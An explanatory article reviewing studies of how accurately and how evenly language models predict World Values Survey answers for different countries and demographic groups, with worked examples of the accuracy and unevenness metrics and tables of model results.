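# How evenly language models predict the values of different demographic groups, and whether globally diverse training data helps

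## What the models are asked to predict and how errors are measured

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to continue a passage word by word from enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. This text contains some information about what people in different places believe, so researchers have begun to use the models to predict how particular people would answer survey questions about values, such as "Could you tell me how secure you feel these days?" The predictions are more accurate for some countries, ages and income levels than for others, a disparity called partiality. Some experiments measure partiality in models as released, and others try to reduce it by training models on survey answers from many populations.

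Survey designers are the most likely users of such predictions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, describe uses that don't replace respondents, such as piloting a questionnaire, testing the analysis before the data arrive, and deciding which groups to oversample. Developers of personalized assistants also need accurate predictions to fit a chatbot's answers to a user's outlook. If a model predicts Germans well and Egyptians badly, a designer who plans a sample with it will make mistakes about Egypt without any warning, because the output is equally fluent for both countries. An Egyptian user may get answers that fit a stereotype rather than her own views. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, warn that such errors can reinforce disparities in the applications people build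 on the predictions.

### Three prediction tasks

The question about security is number 131 in the World Values Survey (WVS), which research teams run in many countries. Respondents choose from an ordered list of answers that begins with "very secure" and "quite secure". Researchers have made three tasks out of questions like this one.

One task is to predict a person's answer to one survey question from their answers to others. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) rewrote 253 World Values Survey questions as first-person statements. For example, one answer to question 131 becomes "I feel very secure these days." The model reads 50 to 200 statements that match a real respondent's answers, then picks the statement most likely to match that respondent's answer to another question.

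Researchers can also replace the other answers with a persona, a short description of a person or group. In one variant, Jiang and colleagues give the model only background facts, drawn from 31 demographic questions and phrased as statements such as "I'm an immigrant to this country". Accuracy on this task has a ceiling that does not depend on the model. If 60% of a group feel very secure, 30% quite secure and 10% not secure, a model given only the group can be right about at most 60% of its members. Even the best possible predictor will therefore be more accurate for a group whose members agree than for a divided one.

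Predicting a group's response distribution, the share of the group that chooses each answer, avoids that ceiling because a perfect score is possible for every group, however divided. Jian and colleagues give the model a second-person persona that states, for instance, a sex, an age band and a country. They then compare the shares the model assigns to the answers with the shares among WVS respondents who fit the description.

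Researchers commonly get such shares from a model in one of two ways. Jian and colleagues label the answers A, B, C and so on and record the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next output. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, instead have the model write out percentages, because letter probabilities tend to be badly calibrated and are unavailable for some models. Jian and colleagues checked their letter method against written answers and found close agreement in their setting. Still, results can differ between two studies because of the method used to get the shares as well as the model tested.

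### The World Values Survey

The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981, and most of the experiments take their human answers from its seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social-science archive, includes 97,220 respondents from that wave in 66 countries and territories. National teams draw representative samples of adults, usually from age 18. *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2020) Cross-National Data-Set* (Haerpfer, Inglehart et al., 2020) gives 1,200 as the effective sample size for larger countries. Most interviews were face to face, but the WVS dataset record shows that a few places, including the United States, Japan and Australia, also used the web, telephone or post. Each team must translate the English master questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks.

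The questions cover family, religion, trust, migration, corruption, science, democracy and many other topics. Few experiments use all of them. Jian and colleagues keep 160 questions whose answers they can compare across 59 countries. Liu and colleagues keep 144 questions that ask for opinions, leaving out those that depend on facts or personal experience.

The survey's coverage is uneven too. Its eighth wave, under way since January 2024, aims to cover more than 80 countries, but the World Values Survey (2025) was still seeking investigators for many countries in Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. Researchers can't use the survey to check a model's predictions for countries where no team has carried it out.

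### Accuracy, Wasserstein distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence

In the tasks about individuals, accuracy is the share of questions on which the predicted answer matches the person's own. Whether a given accuracy is good depends on how many answers are possible. Jiang and colleagues prepared one version of their statements that keeps every gradation of opinion and another that merges answers on the same side. Blind guessing is right about 28% of the time on the first version and 45% on the second.

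Some researchers also measure accuracy for groups, by checking whether the model's most probable answer is the group's most common one. This discards most of the information. Suh and colleagues give the example of a question that most of a group answers with "somewhat likely". Accuracy counts a model that favours "very likely" and one that favours "very unlikely" as equally wrong, although the first is nearly right.

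The Wasserstein distance repairs this by treating the answers as steps on a scale. It is the least amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other. For answers in order there is a short formula. Let $F_H(i)$ be the share of humans who chose answer $i$ or any earlier answer, and $F_M(i)$ the same running total for the model. Then

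$$W = \sum_{i} |F_H(i) - F_M(i)|.$$

If the human shares on a three-step scale are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the model's are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.0, the running totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 for the humans and 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0 for the model. These totals differ by 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which add up to a distance of 0.3. This is also the total probability that has to move one step along the scale to turn the model's shares into the human shares, with 0.2 moving from the first answer to the second and 0.1 from the second to the third.

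Distances can be larger on a long answer scale than on a short one. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, therefore divide the distance by its largest possible value, the number of answers minus one, and subtract the result from 1. A perfect match scores 1, and the worked example scores 1 − 0.3/2 = 0.85. Liu and colleagues use the same score.

Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the order of the answers. One first averages the two distributions, which in the worked case gives 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and then measures how far each distribution lies from that average:

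$$JSD(H,M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i \log_2\frac{h_i}{a_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i m_i \log_2\frac{m_i}{a_i},$$

where $h_i$ and $m_i$ are the human and model shares and $a_i$ is their average. With logarithms to base 2 the result runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model that puts everything on "a fair amount" and a model that puts everything on "not at all" both get the worst possible divergence, while the Wasserstein distance separates them. The compensation is that the divergence also works for questions whose answers have no natural order.

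In the worked case the divergence is about 0.07. Jian and colleagues define accuracy for groups as 1 minus the divergence, which gives 0.93. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) instead subtracts the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, from 1, which gives 0.74. The same error can score 0.74, 0.85 or 0.93 depending on the formula, and the model's top answer is still correct. Scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, but one can compare which groups score higher within each study and whether the gaps between groups shrink.

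Even that comparison needs care with small groups, because a survey only samples them. Suh and colleagues estimated how far a group's answers would differ from those of a fresh sample of the same group. In their American data this floor was 0.013 for people aged 65 and over and 0.043 for people who had not finished high school, so a perfect model would still look worse on the less educated group. Jiang and colleagues summarise unevenness in one number, the Value Inequity Index, which averages the standard deviation of accuracy across groups. None of these measures distinguishes a model that has the centre of opinion wrong from one that has lost the minority views. Dispersion retention, the ratio of the predicted spread to the human one, separately detects the loss in the worked case, where the model leaves out the tenth of the group at the far end.

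### Lean and partiality

To measure partiality, a researcher names a group, has the model predict that group's answers, repeats this for other groups and compares the errors. Partiality is easily confused with lean, which is how close the model's own answers are to one group's opinions when the question names no group. A model can lean towards Germans and still predict Chinese respondents well, as a German sociologist who studies China might.

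Liu and colleagues scored models in both conditions, using English prompts, so their figures for the two countries show the difference. Higher scores mean the models' answers were closer to the human answers.

| Model | China, no persona | Germany, no persona | Gap | China, with persona | Germany, with persona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.018 | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.035 |
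| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.795 | 0.828 | 0.033 | 0.828 | 0.873 | 0.045 |
| GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.883 | 0.048 | 0.895 | 0.913 | 0.018 |

Without a persona, GPT-5's answers are closer to Germany's than to China's, and the gap is larger than for any other model in the comparison. When GPT-5 is told to answer as a member of each country, it predicts both well and most of the gap closes. GPT-3.5-Turbo leans little toward either country without a persona, but the persona improves its predictions for Germany and hardly improves them for China. DeepSeek-V3 predicts both countries better with the persona, but the gap between them widens. Two countries are too few to rank the models on partiality, but they show that neither a model's lean without a persona nor a rise in its accuracy determines whether it predicts groups evenly.

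Both kinds of measurement go back to 2023. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, and compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 demographic groups. All 60 groups were closer to the general American public than any of the models was. Models trained only on web text leaned towards people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback leaned towards liberal, well-educated and richer people. People over 65 were among the groups that all nine models matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues then told the models which of 22 groups to portray when answering 500 contentious questions. Most models improved, but by roughly the same amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained, which was an early sign of partiality as distinct from lean.

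Durmus and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the WVS. When the prompt named no country, the answers of the one model they tested were closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the answers moved towards Russian opinion overall, but answers to individual questions could be badly wrong. About 31% of Russians said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42% said it was acceptable. Answering as a Russian, the model put 73.9% on unacceptable and 0.5% on acceptable. It had put only 0.8% on unacceptable when no country was named, so the prompt turned an underestimate into an overestimate. These models are now old, and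 later sections give newer results.

### Why a model may know some populations better, and what fine-tuning changes

The usual explanation starts with the training text. Some populations have written far more of the web than others, and English is the dominant language. Durmus and colleagues report that most of their model's text was in English and that the people who rated its answers during later training were mainly North Americans. Suh and colleagues add that web text seldom states who holds an opinion. A model may have been trained on thousands of remarks about job security without any sign of the writers' age, income or schooling, so it has little basis for predicting the answers of a persona defined by those traits.

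The amount of text cannot be the whole explanation. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the unprompted answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with good command of Chinese, were closer to opinion in the United States and Chile than in China. They were also surprisingly close to opinion in Slovakia and Mongolia, neither of which supplies much of the web's text. These results show the model's lean and only hint at how well it predicts a group's values. Neither Durmus and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues varied the training text, so an explanation based on it remains plausible but untested in their work.

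Fine-tuning, one way to supply what the web leaves out, means training a released model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the desired output more probable. In survey fine-tuning, the examples are people's recorded answers. Jiang and colleagues build each example from one respondent's statements, a further question with its candidate answers, and the answer the respondent gave. Suh and colleagues use a group, a question and the group's full response distribution. Their training penalizes the model most heavily when it gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. The model in the worked case would incur an infinite penalty because it gave zero probability to an answer that a tenth of the group chose.

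A model with no such training on the task is "off-the-shelf", or zero-shot. Most off-the-shelf chatbots have already had preference training, which uses judgments about which of two outputs is better. This trains them to be good assistants but gives them no direct information about how Egyptians or pensioners answer question 131.

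## Ten models tested on individuals from around the world

Jiang and colleagues tested how well off-the-shelf models can predict individuals' values without training on survey answers. They gave ten models up to 200 facts about a respondent's opinions and had them predict the same person's answers to other questions. The best model was right about 65% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer worldwide to each question would have been right slightly more often. The models' accuracy also differed widely by continent, birth country, immigration status and income.

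All ten models date from 2024 and include versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2. Jiang and colleagues presented the work at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025. Today's models are much stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models perform, but the difficulties in measuring evenness apply to any model.

### The IndieValueCatalog dataset

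Researchers who want AI systems to serve people with different values often sort them into demographic groups. Jiang and colleagues object that this hides the differences between individuals and can stereotype them. They therefore built IndieValueCatalog, a dataset that describes people individually. It covers about 93,000 respondents, using 929 statements written from the 253 survey questions.

The researchers tested the models on 800 respondents and used others to train their own models. They split the questions in three ways. In each split, the models predict the answers to 39 questions, and the known statements come from the other 214. A set of 200 statements therefore covers nearly everything the survey recorded about a person's values, apart from the answers the model has to predict. The three splits add up to 117 predictions per person and about 94,000 per model.

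The main scores come from the version of the statements that merges answers on the same side. Blind guessing is right about 45% of the time on this version.

### How accurate the models were

The ten models' accuracy ranged from about 55% to 64.66%. Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple rule that predicts the world's most common answer for every person. It was right 64.95% of the time, more often than any of the models.

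The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the rule uses the survey's own tallies, which the models didn't have. With no information about the person, GPT-4o scored 54.8%, so it was about ten points worse than the rule at guessing what people in general would answer. Adding 200 statements about the person's other answers raised its score to 63.5%, which closed most of that gap.

The rule is also useless for most of the purposes people have for such predictions. It predicts the same answers for an Egyptian and a German, and it is always wrong when someone holds a minority view. A model with the same accuracy may predict some minority views correctly and make its mistakes elsewhere, so a score near 65% doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing about the person. It does mean that the models were far from understanding individuals well, even when given 200 of each person's answers.

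### Demographics as a guide to individuals

GPT-4o scored 60.3% when given only a person's demographics, such as age, sex, country and income. That is 5.5 points higher than with no information and 3.2 points lower than with the 200 statements. Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographics alone cannot precisely describe a person's values.

I would expect that conclusion to hold, but the 3.2 points are weak evidence for it.

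The order reverses with the version of the statements that keeps every gradation of opinion. GPT-4o scored 40.69% with demographics alone and 35.59% with 200 statements. The statements helped it predict which side of a question a person takes, but not how strongly they hold that opinion. These scores also depend on how well GPT-4o uses the information it is given. A better predictor might extract much more from the same 200 statements, whereas no predictor given only demographics can distinguish two people with the same demographics.

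*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows when demographics matter. The researchers took 480 WVS respondents, 40 from each of 12 countries, and mainly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They prompted the model to act as 14 sociologists. One summarized the respondent's demographics, and each of the others summarized the respondent's answers on one topic, such as religion or migration. The model then used the combined summaries as a profile of the respondent to fill in the questionnaire.

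When the profile covered every topic, demographics added almost nothing to accuracy. The model reproduced 90.78% of the answers with them and 90.54% without, which Wang and colleagues note agrees with earlier findings from IndieValueCatalog. Demographics helped modestly when the researchers hid one topic at a time and had the model infer those answers from the rest of the profile. Accuracy was then 57.4% with demographics and 54.8% without.

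Wang and colleagues also had the model infer people's demographics from their values. Average accuracy ranged from 39.5% for Kenyans to 59.2% for Britons. The model was most accurate on country, identifying every German correctly, but it got age right for only 10% of Kenyans and education right for only 7.5% of Indians. If values and demographics determined each other closely, predictions in both directions should be much more accurate. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, likewise found that profiles of what people value help predict individual differences that demographics miss.

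### The Value Inequity Index

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Jiang and colleagues measure these with the Value Inequity Index. They first sort the test respondents along one demographic dimension, such as income, and compute the model's accuracy for each group. They take the standard deviation of these accuracies, repeat this for the other dimensions, and average the results:

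$$\text{Index} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \sqrt{\frac{1}{G_d}\sum_{g=1}^{G_d}\left(A_{d,g} - \bar{A}_d\right)^2}$$

Here $D$ is the set of dimensions, $G_d$ is the number of groups in dimension $d$, $A_{d,g}$ is the accuracy for group $g$, and $\bar{A}_d$ is the mean of the group accuracies. A lower index means the model's accuracy is more even across groups.

Suppose a dimension has four groups, and a model's accuracies for them are 64%, 58%, 55% and 63%. The mean is 60%, so the groups differ from it by 4, −2, −5 and 3 points. The squares of these differences are 16, 4, 25 and 9, which average 13.5. The index is the square root of that average, 3.67. A model that scores 50% for all four groups gets a perfect 0, even though it is less accurate for every group. The index therefore makes sense only alongside accuracy.

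The formula weights every group equally, whatever its size. It also weights every dimension equally, even when two overlap. For instance, most people live on the continent where they were born, so a model that predicts Africans badly will usually do badly on both continent and birth country, and the index will count much of the same failure twice.

The choice of dimensions matters for the same reason, but the paper mentions 13 dimensions in its text and averages 16 in its results table. If 13 dimensions had an average standard deviation of 2.5 and three more had 1.0 each, including the extra three would lower the index from 2.5 to 2.2 without any change in the model. Comparisons between the ten models are still fair as long as they all use the same dimensions.

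Chance also raises the index, so a perfectly even model would still score above 0. If a dimension divides the 800 people into ten groups of 80, each group's accuracy is based on 9,360 predictions. If these were all independent, chance would typically move a group's score by about half a point. With sixty groups of about 13 people, chance would move it by about 1.2 points. The real figures are higher, because some people are harder to predict than others and a small group may happen to contain many of them. The effect is largest for dimensions with many small groups, so chance may account for part of the unevenness by birth country.

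### Which models and dimensions were most uneven

Llama-3.1-70B was the most even of the ten models, with an index of 1.94, and Qwen2-72B was the least even, with 3.24. If a dimension had only two groups, these values would mean accuracy gaps of about 3.9 and 6.5 points. The two models have 70 and 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so size doesn't explain the difference.

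Average accuracy doesn't explain the differences in evenness either. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o (0513) and Llama-3.1-70B both had an average accuracy of 63.7%, but GPT-4o's accuracy varied more between groups. On these figures, Llama-3.1-70B was the better choice for a survey designer.

The models were most uneven by continent, birth country, immigration status and income. The standard deviation was near 2 for age and small for sex. Sex may make less difference because men and women in the same country give similar answers, so a model that is inaccurate for one will make similar mistakes about the other. People in different countries disagree more, so a model that predicts the answers common in one country will be wrong more often in another.

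Data on human answers partly support this explanation. In their study of 59 countries, Jian and colleagues compared pairs of groups that differed in one attribute and matched on the others. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' answers was 0.478 when they differed in country and 0.214 when they differed in sex. Some groups had as few as 11 members, so chance inflates all the figures, but answers still differ far more by country than by sex. The explanation works less well for income and age. Their divergences were almost equal, at 0.281 and 0.272, yet the ten models predicted answers less evenly across income groups than across age groups. Something other than human differences must contribute to this gap, such as how much the models had learned about poorer people.

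### Whether some groups are simply easier to predict

Even the best possible predictor does better on groups whose members agree with one another, and this difference would count as inequity under the index. This is a serious objection to reading the index as a measure of a model's partiality.

Jiang and colleagues measure the variety of answers within a group with Shannon's Evenness Index. For a question with $S$ possible answers, chosen by shares $p_1, \dots, p_S$ of the group, it is

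$$E = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln S}.$$

The numerator is the Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer of a randomly chosen group member is. Dividing by $\ln S$, the largest possible entropy, makes questions with different numbers of answers comparable. The result is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. A group that splits 60%, 30% and 10% over three answers scores 0.82, and one that splits 90%, 5% and 5% scores 0.36. Despite its name, the index does not measure how evenly a model performs.

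Jiang and colleagues say that the whole Oceania sample comes from New Zealand. People in one country are likely to agree more than people spread over a continent, so a model may score higher on "Oceania" than on Asia without being better at predicting values across the whole region. However, the same wave of the survey also covered Australia. Jian and colleagues count 1,807 Australian respondents and 1,053 New Zealanders. Either the dataset leaves the Australians out or the description is wrong.

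The Value Inequity Index doesn't correct for such differences, though it could do so by subtracting the score a majority guess would get within each group. This correction could even reverse a result. Suppose a majority guess is right about 80% of one group and 55% of another, and a model scores 82% and 65%. The model scores 17 points higher on the first group, but it has learned much more about the second, where it beats the majority guess by 10 points rather than 2.

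Wang and colleagues give evidence that variety does matter. Across topics and countries, prediction accuracy on hidden topics fell as the entropy of the human answers rose. The correlation was −0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation in accuracy. Ethical questions, on which people mostly agree, were easier to predict than the more divisive economic ones. However, much of the correlation may reflect differences between topics, which affect every country, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap between countries comes from variety.

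Jian and colleagues tested directly whether countries with more varied answers are harder to predict, and found no consistent link. They measured how far the answers of comparable groups within a country, such as women of different ages, differed from the groups' average, and correlated this variety with each model's accuracy for the country. A negative correlation would mean that more varied countries were harder to predict. Across nine models, the correlations ranged from −0.402 to 0.231, with a median of 0.132, and seven were zero or positive.

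This result doesn't answer the objection to the Value Inequity Index, for two reasons. The check measures differences between groups within a country, which can be absent even when individuals disagree strongly. If every group in a country splits 50–50 on a question, the measured variety is zero, even though knowing someone's group wouldn't help predict their answer. Jian and colleagues also had their models predict response distributions, which aren't subject to the ceiling on accuracy in predicting individuals' answers.

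A better way to test the objection is to compare two models on the same people, because the variety of opinion is then the same for both and cannot by itself explain why one is more even than the other. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B were tested on the same people and had the same average accuracy, so at least part of the difference in evenness must come from the models.

Wang and colleagues also tested a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two ways of describing people. One was their own profiles, and the other was statements in the style of IndieValueCatalog, again with one topic hidden. They counted an answer as correct if it fell in the same range of opinion as the real one, so the scores are not comparable with those of the ten models from 2024.

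| Country | Accuracy with statements (%) | Accuracy with expert profiles (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 54.1 | 67.8 | 13.7 |
| United States | 50.6 | 61.7 | 11.1 |
| Germany | 58.1 | 67.1 | 9.0 |
| Canada | 56.5 | 64.1 | 7.6 |
| Japan | 49.8 | 54.8 | 5.0 |
| Brazil | 47.0 | 51.8 | 4.8 |
| India | 48.1 | 52.8 | 4.7 |
| Russia | 48.0 | 50.9 | 2.9 |
| Bolivia | 49.4 | 50.9 | 1.5 |
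| China | 57.6 | 58.9 | 1.3 |
| Kenya | 48.3 | 49.3 | 1.0 |
| Egypt | 58.2 | 58.3 | 0.1 |

With statements, the model was most accurate for Egyptians and only moderately accurate for Americans. With the profiles, it was most accurate for Britons and Germans, and Egyptians fell to sixth place, although the respondents and their answers hadn't changed. Average accuracy rose from 52.1% to 57.4%, but accuracy became less even across the 12 countries, with the standard deviation rising from 4.2 to 6.3 points.

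Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the profiles help most in countries with many conflicting values because the summaries resolve contradictions that remain in a list of statements. It is also possible that Gemini has learned more about how opinions fit together in Britain than in Egypt, or that Britons' views on one topic are actually a better guide to their views on another than Egyptians' are. In the last case, Britons would be easier to predict, but Shannon's Evenness Index wouldn't show why because it is calculated separately for each question.

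## Fifty-nine countries compared

Twelve countries are too few to show the kinds of countries where models tend to predict poorly. Jian and colleagues compared 59. They had nine models predict the distribution of each group's responses, which avoids the ceiling on accuracy in predicting individuals' responses. The models were more accurate for Australia, North America and Europe than for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. The most accurate model was far from the most even across groups.

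A computational linguistics journal accepted the study in July 2026, but its nine models date from 2023 and 2024. All are open models, which anyone can download and run, and they have between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Three are from Meta's Llama family, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, two from the Chinese GLM family and one from the French company Mistral.

### The coefficient of variation

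Each persona combines a country with two attributes from sex, age, education and income, such as a person from Ethiopia, aged 18 to 24, whose income is on the eighth of ten steps. Jian and colleagues kept only groups with more than ten respondents and with counterparts in other countries. That left 2,420 groups, with 34 to 47 per country.

The accuracy score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The researchers averaged each group's scores within each of 11 topics and then across the topics, so the 42 questions about social norms together count as much as the four about religion. A country's accuracy, $A_c$, is the average over its groups.

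To measure evenness they used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the 59 country accuracies divided by their mean $\bar{A}$:

$$CV = \frac{1}{\bar{A}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{59}\sum_{c=1}^{59}(A_c - \bar{A})^2}.$$

A lower coefficient means more even accuracy. GLM-4-9B had a mean accuracy of 0.739 and a standard deviation of about 0.036, which gives a coefficient of 0.0486. A model that is equally bad everywhere would score well on this measure, as it would on the Value Inequity Index, so Jian and colleagues also report average accuracy.

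### Accuracy and evenness of the nine models

| Model | Mean accuracy | Coefficient of variation | Gap between best and worst country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.0486 | 0.140 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.0286 | 0.096 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 0.0430 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 0.0451 | 0.135 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.0363 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.0450 | 0.121 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.0546 | 0.122 |
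| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.0446 | 0.102 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.0526 | 0.111 |

GLM-4-9B was the most accurate model but only seventh in evenness. ChatGLM3-6B, an older model from the same family, was the most even. Larger models had no consistent advantage. Llama-3-70B was no more accurate than Llama-3-8B and just as uneven, while Qwen2.5-72B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B but less even.

Because the coefficient divides the standard deviation by the mean, a more accurate model gets a lower coefficient for the same spread. GLM-4-9B had the widest gap between its best and worst countries and the largest standard deviation of the nine models, so it would rank as the least even on the Value Inequity Index, which uses the standard deviation alone.

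Although GLM-4-9B's errors fall more unequally across countries, it scored about 0.66 in its worst country, compared with about 0.62 for ChatGLM3-6B. These scores can be calculated from two figures that Jian and colleagues report, the gap between the highest and lowest country accuracies and the ratio of the lowest to the highest. A survey designer who cares most about the worst-predicted population should therefore prefer GLM-4-9B to ChatGLM3-6B.

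The ranking by evenness is also fragile. When Jian and colleagues gave every question equal weight instead of every topic, the new ranking by evenness had a rank correlation of only 0.567 with the original, compared with 0.933 for the ranking by accuracy. When they left out one topic at a time, the coefficient varied over a range of 0.0053 for the steadiest model and 0.0298 for the least steady. They describe this variation as limited, but the most and least even models in the table are only 0.026 apart, so the choice of topics can shift one model's coefficient by as much as the gap between them.

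The order of the countries is much steadier. When the researchers reweighted the questions or dropped a topic, the new rankings correlated with the original at about 0.94 or higher.

They also repeated the test in 20 countries with questions on the environment, health, gender and national identity from another survey, the International Social Survey Programme. GLM-4-9B was again the most accurate, at 0.737, and Qwen2.5-72B was again the least even, but Mistral-7B replaced ChatGLM3-6B as the most even. The repeat confirms that accuracy differs between countries. More than half of these countries are in Europe and none is in Latin America, so the results are weak evidence of which regions the models predict least accurately.

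### Income, internet use and governance

Jian and colleagues then compared the country ranking with national statistics. Most models were more accurate for countries with higher income per head, more internet users and better scores on the World Bank's governance indicators, which include measures of corruption and the rule of law. They were also more accurate for countries that rank as individualist on the scales of Geert Hofstede, a psychologist who compared national cultures, and less accurate for countries where people more readily accept unequal power.

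The links with income and internet use also appear in an unrelated survey. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) examines what people in 125 countries believe about how many of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicted these beliefs, and all four made smaller errors for richer countries and those with more internet use. But income accounted for only 11% to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model, and internet use for 8% to 24%, so most of the variation must come from something else, including chance.

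### Trust in family in Iraq and the United States

Question 58 of the World Values Survey asks how much people trust their family. About 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis trust theirs completely. GLM-4-9B predicted about 40% for both countries.

The same prediction is much more accurate for the United States than for Iraq. If we merge all the other answers into one and take the Iraqi figure as exactly 95%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the prediction and the human answers is 0.03 for the United States and 0.28 for Iraq, so the accuracies are 0.97 and 0.72. The accuracy is uneven because a model that makes the same prediction for every country does well only where opinion happens to be close to that prediction. Iraqis' near-unanimity would make individual Iraqis easy to predict on this question, but it lowered the model's accuracy because the model's prediction was hedged.

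Jian and colleagues report that predictions lean towards American opinion. On more than half of the questions, GLM-4-9B's prediction for Iraq was closer to the real American answers than to the real Iraqi ones. The pattern was clearest on questions where the two countries differ most. They suggest that the model defaults to the views most common in its training text even when the persona names another country.

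The trust question fits this account only partly, because 40% is also well below the American figure. If a model spreads its probability widely across the answers, its predictions will also resemble American responses whenever Americans are more divided than Iraqis. Jian and colleagues examined this pair because the two countries contrast strongly, and predictions for other badly predicted countries may not lean toward American responses in the same way.

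### Why the correlations don't show causes

Income, internet use, governance and individualism tend to go together. Norway scores higher than Nigeria on all four, so comparing national rankings can't isolate which one matters, if any does. Jian and colleagues call the correlations diagnostic rather than causal.

The human samples also differ in size between countries. The survey panel includes 4,018 Canadians but only 1,200 Iraqis, and a smaller sample lowers the score of even a perfect model. The difference in sample size probably explains little of a gap as wide as 0.14, but it favours some of the richer countries.

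A country may also be hard to predict because its opinions are unusual. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) examined this possibility in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, using a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated the appropriateness of 15 kinds of behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations. The researchers had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate every society's average ratings.

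All four models made smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. But developed societies also had norms closer to those of other societies, and their ratings varied more from one situation to the next. Both properties were associated with smaller errors. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for them, most or all of the link with development disappeared.

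The adjustment doesn't rule out bias in the models. A model with little information about a society will tend to give an average answer, which is most wrong for unusual societies. Consistent with this, the four models predicted differences between societies less than half as large as the real ones. The adjustment does show that a model could have equally little information about rich and poor societies and still predict the rich ones better. The human ratings are also limited, because about 70% of the respondents in a typical society were students.

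### Newer models told which country to predict

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) measured how much naming a country improves a model's answers. The study, presented at a machine-learning workshop in July 2026, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on 101 World Values Survey questions. It covered 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan, Hindi in India and French in Canada.

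Each model first answered in English with no country named. This was its baseline. The researchers then asked the same questions in the local language with four kinds of prompt. One named no country. Another had the user state a country ("I am from Jordan"), a third told the model to answer as if it were from there, and the last asked how someone from there would answer. The score is

$$\text{gain} = d(B,H) - d(R,H),$$

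where $B$ is the baseline answer, $R$ the new answer and $H$ the country's response distribution. For ordered answers, $d$ is the Wasserstein distance divided by its largest possible value. A positive gain means that the prompt brought the model closer to the country's real answers.

| Model | Gain, local language only | Gain, user from the country | Gain, model answers as if from the country | Gain, model predicts someone from the country | Movement from baseline, prediction prompt |
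|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.209 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.255 |

Three of the four models did best when asked to predict a country's answers, while Claude did equally well with that prompt and when told to answer as if from the country. The gains were modest. The prediction prompt cut GPT-5.4's distance from the real answers from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth, and Claude's from 0.312 to 0.293, about 6%. GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.261 on average, so much of the movement brought them no closer to the real answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) similarly reports that answers moved towards those of the named country but consistently stopped short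 of them.

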